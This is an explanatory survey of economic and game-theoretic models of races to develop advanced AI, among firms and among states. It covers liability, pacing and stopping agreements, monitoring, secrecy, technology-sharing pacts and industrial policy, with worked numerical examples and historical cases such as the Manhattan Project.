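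Firms can learn from a rival's catastrophe only if they and their customers survive it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm. If the first catastrophe were irreversible, firms could not use what they learned from a launch.

Choi and colleagues would set a firm's liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the total damage and C is what customers gain for each dollar of profit, so that the firms' joint choice matches the best choice for society. If customers gain $3 for every dollar the firm earns, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the damage but receive only a quarter of the benefit.

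Even the right liability rules would not stop firms from racing each other for the market. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reduce the first-mover advantage. They would also give academic researchers more computing power and data, to encourage a wider range of approaches. Open models could work against that variety, since companies that build on the same model may inherit the same faults. Where fear of missing out drives the race, Choi and colleagues think governments may have to regulate risky deployments directly.

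## Can rivals hold back without a regulator?

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms whose products are 60% likely to be unsafe are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to wait if it believes the other will. Rivals in this position may not need a regulator, but they do need some confidence in each other. At 55%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting safety than by waiting, whatever its rival does, so each would break a promise to wait, even though both would be better off if they both kept it.

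### From dilemma to coordination

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same race can take either form. Its model is of two countries but also works for firms. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 75%. Hurrying by either firm also makes the technology more dangerous, which lowers both firms' payoffs by the same amount, c.

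In the tables, the first number in each cell is firm A's expected payoff and the second is firm B's. If c is 1, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If c is 3, they are in a coordination game:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

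A firm that hurries while its rival is careful adds 25 percentage points to its chance of coming first. First place is worth 8 more than second, so the expected gain is 2. A firm with a careful rival therefore prefers to hurry if the shared cost is below 2 and to be careful if it is above 2.

When its rival is already hurrying, a firm bears the shared cost c whatever it does, so it still gains 2 by hurrying too. Both firms hurrying therefore remains an equilibrium however large c is. But as c rises, a firm needs less confidence that its rival will be careful. If c is 3, the firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to be careful, and if c is 10, that threshold falls to 20%.

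This depends on the assumption that a second hurrying firm adds no danger. If it added half as much danger as the first, each firm would be careful whenever c was above 4, whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues call this kind of situation "safe harmony". They also describe a situation that cannot arise between equals, in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and the laggard races because the pause gives it an opening.

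People who disagree about racing to build AGI often disagree about which table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is a country's best choice whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Their statements fit either table, because firms in both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether a company would speed up if its rivals had already stopped.

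Abraham and colleagues assume that the competitors agree about the risk. If one firm believes the cost is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first hurries whatever the second does. The second then hurries too, because it expects a payoff of 3 from hurrying and only 1 from being careful.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, firms can hold back if they can respond to each other. Suppose c is 1, the firms choose again every month, and there is a 10% chance each month that one of them reaches AGI. Both start out careful, but if either hurries, both will hurry from the next month on. A firm that hurries first expects 7 if the race ends before its rival can respond and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5.2, compared with 6 if it stays careful. The threat of retaliation deters hurrying as long as the chance of AGI in any one month is below 50% and the firms earn the same from their existing products at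 either speed. It would fail if everyone knew which month would be the last, since nobody could punish a firm for hurrying then, and the same reasoning would apply to the month before.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. It comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

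A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which its profit would grow if it alone advanced with the risk of disaster. While the growth rate is higher, the firm will continue even if its rival stops. Once the risk is higher, it prefers to stop if its rival does. For two firms that are level, the first date when this happens is the upper bound on how far they push the technology. Fudenberg and Koh describe this bound as the point where a firm would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

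The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival were still at the start. The rival is actually further along, which in this model makes advancing at least as attractive, so the last firm to stop always reaches at least the lower bound.

Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 2% a year and doubles with each year of progress. Better technology raises profits by 10% a year. A firm that advances while an equally advanced rival stands still also wins customers, which adds another 30% a year. The upper bound on the risk at which the firms stop is then 40% a year. A firm whose rival never started would have few customers left to win after three years, so it would stop when the risk reached about 18%. If the two firms decided together, neither could gain customers from the other, and they would stop at 10%.

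| Stopping point | Years of progress | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Joint benchmark | 2.3 | 11% |
| Lower bound | 3.2 | 20% |
| Upper bound | 4.3 | 42% |

In this example, the firms stop without a regulator, but always later than they would if they chose jointly. They either stop together at the upper bound, or one stops early and the other goes on a little longer. They can't both plan to stop on the same earlier date, because each would then want to keep going and take the other's customers.

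The upper bound holds because each firm sees at once when the other stops. Suppose firm A stops after 4.3 years. Firm B could still raise its profit by advancing alone, but the gain would be no greater than its loss from the danger, so it stops too. Firm A can foresee this, so it knows it can end the danger for both by stopping first. In the payoff tables, a firm had no such influence over its rival's choice. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the others to see it and follow.

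If the finished technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it, firms have less reason to stop. They cannot escape the existing risk, so they consider only how much further progress would add to it. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year, and another year of progress would raise the permanent risk of disaster by two percentage points. If the existing risk is 5% a year, that extra year would reduce a firm's value by about 20%. If the existing risk is 35%, it would reduce it by only 5%, because the firm already has little future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". A firm that could raise its profit by 10% by continuing would stop in the first case but not in the second.

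### Delay and distrust

Stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rival notices only after a delay. Until then, the rival's technology improves while the firm's stands still, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through a very dangerous race in which, if their unit of time is taken as a year, disaster strikes after one year on average. If both firms stop, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race forever, each can expect 1.18 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival never does can expect 0.74.

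Here, racing forever can be an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually. Each would rather be the second to stop, so they may keep racing past the upper bound, but not for long if detection is fast, because they then gain little by waiting. The 15-year threshold depends on how much better a joint stop is than racing, so firms in a less dangerous race would need to notice sooner.

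Distrust is a bigger obstacle to restraint. Suppose each firm is unsure whether its rival is sensible or a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster. If trust is intermediate, sensible firms may all stop immediately or all race forever. If trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first. With an even chance that the rival is sensible and an average delay of one year, two sensible firms would both race forever at most 1.5% of the time.

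Faster detection does not always help. The table shows the same race when a firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. Payoffs are in years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1.18.

| Average delay | Stop now, as a sensible rival would | Wait to see whether the rival has stopped | Stop first, and a sensible rival follows when it notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
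| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes 40 months to arrive, two sensible firms can both stop at the same time, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes 12 months, proof comes soon enough that each firm prefers to wait for it. Neither will stop first, because that is worth less than racing, so both race to disaster. If it takes four months, stopping first is worthwhile, so one firm can stop and the other can follow.

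The first kind of stopping disappears when the average delay falls below about 28 months, and the second becomes possible below about seven. Even then, the firms may not stop. With a four-month delay, Fudenberg and Koh show only that two sensible firms will both race forever at most 66% of the time, and instant detection would lower that limit only to 30%. When firms have almost no trust in each other, better monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for it.

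### Pausing until safety catches up

An AI company that stops training larger models can start again, and what is dangerous today may be safe once researchers understand it better. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for both. In its model, two firms can each change their speed at any time, choosing anything from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capability does not exceed the level of safety, but if it does, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

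Firms that pace themselves keep their development level with safety. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits or moves only as fast as safety does. To compare this with racing, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing forever worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk, which may rise.

Their worked example is easier to follow with annual rates. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances half as fast as capability can, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The table gives each firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, when both firms' capability starts level with safety.

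| Effective hazard | Both pace themselves | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 4.0 | 4.4 | Only racing |
| 9% a year | 4.0 | 3.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% a year | 4.0 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

The boundaries lie at 5% and 10%. When two level firms both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% when both pace themselves. If the effective hazard is less than this five-point difference, both firms prefer a race, so their racing is not a failure to cooperate. But the model counts only the firms' lost profits, so the race could still be terrible for everyone else.

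When the hazard is above 5%, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can make this happen alone. A leader that slows to half speed loses 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, because its rival keeps taking customers at the same rate. If the rival will race forever, slowing down isn't worth that loss when the hazard is below 10%. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, because the leader sets the level of danger until the rival catches up.

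Whether the leader waits for its rival to catch up depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose the hazard is 9% and the leader is a year of development ahead. If it races on, it can expect 3.45 years of its current profit. If it waits, it can expect 3.40 years when the rival keeps racing after catching up, and 3.70 when the rival slows down too.

The threat of a permanent race can also keep both firms at the pace of safety. If either firm departs from that pace, both race from then on. The threat is believable between 5% and 10%, because in that range a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

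The boundaries depend on the technology and the firms. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, and the risk were the same however far capability was ahead of safety, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. Greater patience also favours pacing if the danger increases as capability gets further ahead, since patient firms care more about the later, riskier years.

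A higher hazard also favours pacing, so the effect of safety research depends on what it achieves. Research that lets safety advance faster makes pacing easier, but research that only lowers the hazard of being ahead of safety may tip firms into a race, much like the partial safety improvements in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Firms whose capability is already ahead of safety may not pause to let safety catch up. If the hazard is a constant 9% whenever capability is ahead, two equally advanced firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and they would still face the hazard in the meantime. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

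### Hidden models

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. A firm that secretly develops at full speed gains a lead before rivals can respond, and a longer lag gives it a larger lead. The threat of a race afterwards deters the firm less because it would start that race ahead.

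With the annual rates above and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is:

| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most just above the lower boundary, where pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which studies the risks of frontier models, follow their research from inside.

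In this race model, a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, a secret sprint would be dangerous before any rival could respond, and these lags would not apply.

In this model, a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in the earlier model of *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could prevent firms from stopping. Those firms doubted that their rivals would ever stop, and when they could find out quickly, they were tempted to wait for proof. Here, each firm knows that its rival responds to incentives, so detecting cheating sooner only lets it respond sooner.

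### Does it help to know how good rivals are?

Knowing that a rival has slowed down is different from knowing how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 are both completely safe if neither knows any capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

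That ranking can change if luck helps decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is then less dangerous than private information, unless luck has very little effect. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and luck weakens the temptation to cut safety when teams learn they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations imply that two teams that know they are evenly matched will each choose a safety level of 2/(me) or 1, whichever is lower, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

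| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after cutting safety by 0.1 | Safety level of two level teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

In one of the paper's examples, with this enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information is more dangerous than public information until decisiveness passes 6, when public information becomes more dangerous. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts safety in the hope that the rival is weak too, and it can't tell when the effort is hopeless.

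When teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, the danger is still never greater than when each team knows only its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win. But a frontier lab can test its own models, so keeping teams this ignorant isn't a realistic policy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed how advanced its rival was. It then hurried, and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and had built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the idea that publicity is dangerous when rivals are close, but they are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

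In a plain-language summary of the same research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that top AI labs published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. They think uncertainty about how the technology will develop explains this. Labs might also have invested in safety because customers wanted reliable products, or because safety work improved their models.

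Teams in these models choose their safety level only once, so information can change only how tempting it is to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, observation helps because a firm learns what its rival is doing now, which does not require ranking the firms' models.

In principle, rivals could get the benefit without the temptation if an inspector confirmed that each lab was keeping to an agreed pace but did not publish how good its models were. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because the records that show how fast a lab is training its models, such as logs of its computing use, also give rivals a good idea of how capable those models will be.

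## Are races between states more dangerous than races between firms?

Many of the models discussed so far would work equally well for firms or states. Abraham and colleagues wrote theirs for two countries, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be either. Since the equations are the same in both cases, any difference in danger must come from the values put into them.

| Feature | Firms | States |
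|---|---|---|
| Enmity | High if losing would mean bankruptcy | High if losing would mean domination, but possibly low when the disaster is human extinction |
| Prize | Profits, which firms can agree to share | Power over a rival, which is hard to share |
| Harm the competitor counts | Its own losses and whatever the law makes it pay | Its own citizens' losses, but not foreigners' |
| Liability and courts | A court can enforce a contract or award damages, up to the firm's assets | No court can force a powerful state to pay |
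| Checking on restraint | A regulator can demand access | A state needs its rival's consent, or spies |
| Number of competitors | Several | Usually two |

Theorists mostly assume these differences. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race between two economies, each of which values its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient, ψ, times its rival's. The paper assumes ψ is positive, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. Both economies cut safety to the minimum, as one would expect when the payoff has no term for a disaster.

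The models show how much each difference matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = 1, two states with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster. Five firms with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60% chance, because the larger number of competitors outweighs the lower enmity.

States may also have a reason to be more careful. Fudenberg and Koh point out that competitors find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they count any of the losses to society. In the earlier example, a month of testing was worth $230 million to society. A government whose citizens and companies would suffer half of the damage would value the month at $115 million, so it would pay the $100 million that the testing costs, which even a merged firm refused to do. But governments may not weigh harm to their citizens so carefully, and half of the damage would still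 fall on people they don't answer to.

### How military races differ

Koubi (1999) argues in *Military Technology Races* that rivalry between states often becomes a race for better technology because a new weapon can change the balance of power. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80% of its military research. From 1981 to 1987, the US defence budget grew by 38% in real terms, while military research spending doubled.

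Koubi gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable if it had worked. A firm that loses a patent race misses a new market but usually keeps its existing business, whereas a state that loses a military race may also lose the protection it had before the race began, which makes the gap between winning and losing larger.

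On the other hand, no patent stops a state from building a weapon that its rival built first. The loser can still try to restore the balance, so second place may be worth more than in a patent race. Koubi's earlier model, in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), gives results much like those for firms. Countries spend most when they are level, the leader outspends the laggard, and both spend more as the laggard catches up. These results are about spending, not directly about safety.

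### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when a catastrophe would ruin both sides, making it bigger does not make them more careful. In the model, two states can deploy AGI at any moment, and the first to do so takes the whole prize.

Let V be what the technology is worth if it works, q the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D what a catastrophe would cost each state. A state that deploys first can expect

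qV − (1 − q)D − I.

A state that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but faces the same danger, so it can expect

−(1 − q)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state prefers to go first whenever qV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose q is 80% and I is 10. The table gives the lowest V at which a state would deploy, depending on what it compares deployment with.

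| Comparison | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys first | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Nobody deploys, counting the state's own losses | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Nobody deploys, counting both states' losses | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Between the first two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to lose from doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D widens it by raising the value at which deployment would be worthwhile, without making the states wait longer. The third threshold, the joint benchmark, leaves out harm to other countries.

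Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds its fire can expect to survive if its rival fears retaliation, so the harm from a war counts fully against striking first. Holding back in the AGI race gives a state no such protection.

A larger catastrophe can even lead a state to deploy sooner if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own technology has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 100, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so its threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. Both states may believe they are the more careful one, although at least one must be wrong.

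### Making the winner pay

The states would wait if going first carried a liability that the other side did not share. Tan calculates that a private liability of 2D would raise the lower threshold to the joint benchmark. In the example, a state that had to pay 200 after a catastrophe, on top of its own losses, would not deploy until V reached 62.5. A liability of 50 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

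Nobody could collect such a payment after the end of the world, so Tan would make the developer deposit the money before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The figure of 2D is for a developer that pays only if its technology proves unsafe. If the developer forfeited the deposit whether or not the technology proved unsafe, 40 would be enough in the example.

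Even that may be more than anyone could deposit, since D stands for global ruin. Tan accepts this and thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that people survive. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to hold the deposit and decide whether to return it. A government can do this with a firm under its jurisdiction, but no authority has that power over the United States or China. The remedy therefore suits races between firms better than the race between states in the model.

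The alternative, guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, has the same problem. In the example, a share of 40% would raise the threshold to 62.5, but a state that had just gained overwhelming power would have little reason to hand over the money.

Tan also predicts that a survivable AI disaster would do little to slow the race. The disaster might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D has already cancelled out. Only a disaster that led to new liability rules or a division of the prize would change their behaviour.

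### When shared danger does restrain rivals

The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose V is 25 and D is 100, which is inside the suicide region. A state that deploys first expects to lose 10, and one that lets its rival deploy first expects to lose 20. If neither deploys, both get zero, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. It should deploy only if it expects its rival to deploy, which makes this a coordination game like the one in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues.

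Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas a rival in a race already under way can be expected to keep going. Another argument is that if the technology becomes more valuable every year, even a state with no rival will eventually find it worth deploying. When two states are racing, each will want to move just before the other does, then just before that, and so on back to the lowest threshold. This argument is weaker if each state can see the other preparing and get ready just as fast, because then neither can count on being first.

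Polborn's players, by contrast, are more careful when a catastrophe would be worse. When a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad compared with the prize, the risk in Polborn's two-player example falls from 9.1% to 4.3%. A player who takes less care in Polborn's model adds danger that would not otherwise exist, whereas a state that deploys first in Tan's model only replaces a danger that its rival was about to create. Shared risk therefore restrains competitors only when they think their own restraint will make the world safer.

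Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about states. They call the race to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could rely on the other. In their view, the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state about to fall behind might start a war to stop its rival from gaining that advantage. They also warn that a race could lead to a loss of control over AI and undermine liberal democracy.

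### Two RAND models of the United States and China

Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation can also depend on what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 2 by hurrying and bears a shared cost of 1. Suppose each country must choose one speed and keep to it. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, both will stay careful only if a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by hurrying while the other stays careful. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Cooperation is therefore harder when both sides think AGI is near.

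A careful country might earn more in the meantime by using the resources it saves to spread existing AI through its economy. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on this while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced AI. If so, the two countries may not face the same temptation to hurry. The model assumes that they are identical and that each government can decide how fast its companies go.

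The second RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage. The two countries' economies would grow most if both cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root found that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible if misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology create shared risks that build up over time.

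The two models give different results for repeated races. In the first, countries can respond to each other only by changing their own speed, so the prospect of future rounds gives them a reason to behave well. In the second, they can also damage each other's programmes. A firm that sabotaged a rival could be prosecuted, which is one reason to expect firms to compete less destructively than states.

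Both models allow cooperation when the shared danger is large enough, but each side still has to believe that the other is cooperating. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation is difficult because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. An inspector who found a large data centre would still have to work out whether it was being used to design drugs or weapons.

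### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and they had to weigh that risk against the risk of losing to Nazi Germany. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. According to Polborn, Compton later decided that the project would stop if calculations put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

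Suppose the bomb would have raised the chance of winning the war by 10 percentage points. Someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of extinction in return has an enmity of about 0.00003, even though the Nazis were about as hostile as a rival could be. The disaster in this case would have killed everyone, and one that killed fewer people would imply a higher figure. States that are bitter enemies may therefore not always have high enmity.

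Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely. The calculation relied on theory that could have been wrong. An early hydrogen bomb test, for example, released two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged one ingredient. Hans Bethe was sure that the atmosphere would not ignite, while Enrico Fermi joked that the chance was about 10%. If the risk was 1%, which Polborn suggests is a more realistic estimate, going ahead for the same 10-point gain implies an enmity of at least 0.09.

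The fear may have had some effect in Germany too. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. He said this contributed to the decision not to pursue a bomb. If he was right, the shared danger restrained one side. But Speer was writing from memory decades later, and German officials also doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war.

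Many scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that Germany was ahead, but it had given up on a wartime bomb in 1942. An Allied intelligence mission found evidence of this in late 1944. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb helps to explain why the project began and moved so fast, but it can't explain why the scientists accepted whatever risk remained on the day of the test.

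### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could try to persuade a laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

In one model, two states do AI research that brings small benefits along the way and may at any point produce a transformative breakthrough. The research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. The states can make a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

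The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first and no longer has to fear the laggard's accidents. The laggard gives up any chance of winning, but it gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree depends on the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, they agree only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard still has a good chance of winning and would rather race. If it is three or more, the leader would rather risk a race than share what it knows. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

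It occurs when winning matters a lot and the smaller discoveries are valuable enough to keep a laggard in the race even when it is far behind. If those discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the pact or drop out. Lower stakes do not always help, because when the cost of losing in the example falls from 4 per period to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer it.

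A leader can persuade its rival to stop racing by sharing technology, but cash may not work. If the leader paid cash, it would pull further ahead every year, until the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat remains credible. Firms could in principle solve the problem with a court-enforced contract, but competition law would usually forbid one firm from paying another to stay out of a market.

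Stafford and Trager found that the pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Cheating is less tempting when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are likely and severe. But the pact doesn't stop the leader from building the dangerous technology, and the laggard has to accept that its rival will one day have it.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between those with the weapons and those without. The final 1968 text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

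However, alliances also discouraged some countries from building weapons, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb. The treaty dealt with a weapon that already existed, so the leaders had no future breakthrough to protect.

### How rivalry between states reaches firms

Governments can draw their companies into a race between states by subsidising them or by restricting a rival's access to technology. Firms may also come to share their government's hostility towards the rival, which would make them less careful.

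A subsidy can make a race more dangerous even if it goes to the more careful developer. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing power affects the split. A subsidy often reduces the danger if the developer receiving it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often increase the danger if that developer is only somewhat more so.

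An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60% but also intensifies the race, making each developer's technology five percentage points more likely to cause a disaster.

| Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if its rival wins | Chance of disaster without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
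| 10% | 50% | 34% | 31% |
| 40% | 50% | 46% | 49% |

A government that wants to help its own industry may easily convince itself that its companies are the careful ones. The example shows that being right about this isn't enough.

Controls on chip exports are meant to widen the leader's advantage. In October 2022, the US government announced new controls on exports of advanced computing and chip-making items to China. Abraham and colleagues cite these controls among several measures that successive administrations have used to promote innovation at home and keep critical technology from rivals. Stafford and Trager point out that governments can also restrict exports of data and limit academic collaboration with other countries.

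A wider lead gives American labs more time for safety work, if they choose to use it that way. It could also tempt a hostile rival that is behind to take bigger risks, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found, or leave the United States too far ahead to want a pact.

The better the controls work, the more they weaken the argument that American companies cannot slow down because a foreign rival will not wait. But even a comfortable lead may allow only a limited delay. If a Chinese lab were one year behind and would not slow down, American labs could delay by about a year before it caught up. Gan's model, which leaves out foreign competitors, still gives a 47% chance of catastrophe after a one-year delay.

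## When does competition reward safety?

Race models usually assume that safety work slows a firm down and doesn't attract customers. If either assumption fails, rivalry can give firms a reason to be careful. A safer product may sell better or break down less often, and a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes has more to lose by hurrying.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' race shows how much this could matter. In their model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose that customers prefer the safer product, or that it is also more reliable, and that this wins back a share v of the lost ground. Cutting safety by ε then raises a team's chance of winning by only (1 − v)ε/μ, and teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level of

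s = μ/(en(1 − v)),

with the usual ceiling of 1.

Liability works differently, because safety still costs as much ground as before. Suppose the winner must pay damages of L if its technology causes a disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Winning is then worth se − (1 − s)L more than losing, and extra danger costs the winner 1 + L times as much as before, so the teams choose

s = (L + μ(1 + L)/n)/(e + L).

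The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Change to the race | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Safety wins back a quarter of the lost ground | 33% | 73% |
| Safety wins back half of the lost ground | 0% | 60% |
| Damages equal to a quarter of a safe win | 30% | 60% |
| Damages equal to a safe win | 0% | 30% |

Customers therefore don't have to value safety enough to make up for all the speed a firm loses by being safer. Making up for half of it is enough with two teams, and 80% is enough with five. Damages help because only the firm that caused the disaster pays them, as with private liability in Tan's model of states. But they help only if the firm survives the disaster and has the money to pay.

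### When markets, courts and regulators do their job

Askell and colleagues argue that an AI company that cares only about profit would still invest the socially optimal amount in safety if markets worked well and both the company and its customers knew exactly how much harm to expect. Because these conditions don't hold, the company's incentives to invest in safety come from a mix of customers, courts and regulators.

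| Source of pressure | Rewards safety if | A difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They can judge safety before buying or from a product's record, and will pay more or switch | The record comes too late if the first failure is irreversible |
| Liability law | Victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it | Many companies may contribute to a diffuse harm, such as a loss of trust in online information |
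| Regulation | Regulators can measure the risk and keep up with the technology | Companies can move to countries with weaker rules |

The company also has to know how safe its own product is. If the company overestimates that safety, it will invest too little even when its customers would have paid for more. And it has to expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, since a damaged reputation does little harm to a firm that is about to leave the market.

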